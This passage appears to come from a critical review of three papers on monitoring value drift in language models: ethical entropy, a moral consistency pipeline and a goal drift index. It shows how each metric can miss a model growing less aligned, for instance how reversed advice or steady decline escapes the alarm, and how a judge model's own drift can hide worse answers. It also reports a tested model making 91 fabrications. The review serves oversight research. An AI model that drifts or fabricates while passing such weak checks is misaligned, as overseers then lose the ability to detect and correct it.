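Entropy is zero if all the answers fall into one category and about 1.61 if they are spread evenly over all five. It measures only spread, so it doesn't depend on which category the answers are in. The next table shows the entropy for a model whose answers are all helpful but not all aligned.

| Aligned answers | Misaligned answers | Ethical entropy |
|---|---|---|
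| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

A model whose share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 100% would appear to have recovered completely. The operator could easily avoid this error by monitoring that share directly, since the classifier has already counted the misaligned answers.

The Moral Consistency Pipeline does have a direction, because a higher score is supposed to mean a more ethical answer. But its measure of stability over time loses it again. If E is the average score in each of T evaluation cycles, stability is

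$$1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left|E_{t+1}-E_t\right|$$

If the score falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.60 over 100 steps, it changes by only 0.002 at each step, so the stability is 0.998, close to the maximum.

The component scores are also doubtful measures of ethics. The reasoning score is the similarity between the prompt and the answer, so a model could score highly by repeating the prompt.

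The goal drift index compares the model's current answer with its first one in four ways and adds up the results:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}$$

The first term uses embeddings and is 0 for identical meanings and 0.5 for unrelated ones. The second compares how often each word occurs, and the third compares features such as length and use of lists. The fourth compares the recent answers as a group with the original ones. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and an alarm limit of 0.44 using a small set of answers that people had labelled as drifted or not.

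An index of this kind measures only how much an answer changes, so correcting a false statement may raise it as much as introducing one. Changing "do not share your password" to "do share your password" reverses the advice but hardly changes the words or the format, and embeddings often place such sentences close together. Even an answer on an unrelated subject that shares no words with the first one adds only 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.12, or 0.31, through the first two terms. This does not trigger an alarm unless the format or the overall distribution also changes.

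### Experiments without a known change in values

None of the three papers tested a monitor for value drift in the obvious way, by changing a model's values and checking whether the monitor detected the change. Models trained on insecure code would be good test cases.

Fadli compared less aligned and more aligned versions of four models, using 100 prompts about common misconceptions and harmful requests. The average entropy was 0.70 for the less aligned versions and 0.12 for the more aligned versions. This suggests that alignment training makes behaviour more uniform, but it is not evidence of drift, because the comparison is between different models. The versions of Claude and Gemini from before alignment training are not public, so Fadli used earlier released models, which had also had alignment training.

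The paper reports that the less aligned models drifted by about 0.013 per interaction over 1,000 simulated interactions. This is impossible at the constant rate Fadli assumed, because entropy would rise by 13 and its maximum is 1.61. In one of the paper's case studies, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 per interaction.

The proposed alarm would also be too sensitive to use. It collects 50 answers to each new prompt and sounds whenever their entropy differs by more than 0.001 from the previous prompt's. If all 50 answers to one prompt fall in the same category, but one answer to the next prompt falls in a different category from the rest, entropy changes by 0.098, almost 100 times the limit. The published procedure would then start retraining the model.

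Jamshidi and colleagues used their pipeline to generate 500 prompts about fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.793 on average and DeepSeek 0.807, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pipeline classed 4.7% and 3.9% of their answers, respectively, as unsafe. Higher scores were strongly correlated with lower toxicity (−0.81). Part of this correlation is built in because the score includes a penalty for toxicity, though the researchers treat it as a finding about the models.

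The paper's evidence for stability over time is that scores were unrelated to response latency, the time a model takes to answer. Latency is measured in seconds and has no bearing on whether the model's values change over months. The highest reported score, 1.00, is also higher than the published formula allows if toxicity is never negative. In that case, the safety score is at most 0.5, and so the total is at most 0.825.

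Sahoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. The model revised its answers for up to 20 cycles, using feedback on their quality and on any rules it had broken. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The goal drift index averaged 0.32 to 0.35 in each area, below the limit of 0.44.

The paper concludes that its safeguards kept the model aligned. But the study did not run the same tasks without the safeguards, so it can't show how much the model would have drifted otherwise. The truthfulness tasks also produced 170 violations of explicit rules, including 91 fabrications, although the average index on those tasks was only 0.354. For an operator worried about false statements, the rule checks were more informative than the index.

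The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the share of tasks that converged, meaning that quality stopped changing, as both 91.5% and 27.5%. It reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task, although revisions were supposed to stop once a task converged.

### When the judge changes

Any measure of values in text depends on a judge, and the judge can drift too. Suppose an operator uses a second language model to find unacceptable answers. The share it reports is

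$$\text{reported share} = \text{detection rate} \times r + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-r)$$

where r is the true share. The table shows what the operator would see after two different changes.

| | True share | Detection rate | False positive rate | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% |
| The judge becomes stricter | 5% | 80% | 5% | 8.8% |
| Answers get worse, the judge more lenient | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |

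In the second row, the operator would investigate a change that never happened. In the third, the number of unacceptable answers has doubled, but the reported share has hardly changed. The third case could happen if a supplier updates both models in the same way, for instance by training them on the same new data.

An operator can detect changes in the judge by keeping a set of old answers with human labels and having the judge grade them again every month. The operator can also avoid such changes by using one fixed version of the judge. But a fixed judge may not recognise new kinds of bad answers, and testing it on old answers will not reveal this, so people also have to label a random sample of recent answers. The operator can then correct the judge's total as Zhang and colleagues corrected a second model's labels for a deployed classifier.

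Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluators can also drift. They also acknowledge that a model that was misaligned from the start may pass their test, because they measure only its distance from the starting point. A fixed judge preserves the opinions of the people who labelled its training data. For the ethical entropy classifier, three annotators labelled 1,500 answers and agreed on most of them. A fourth, more senior annotator settled the disagreements, so the classifier learned one person's view on those answers.
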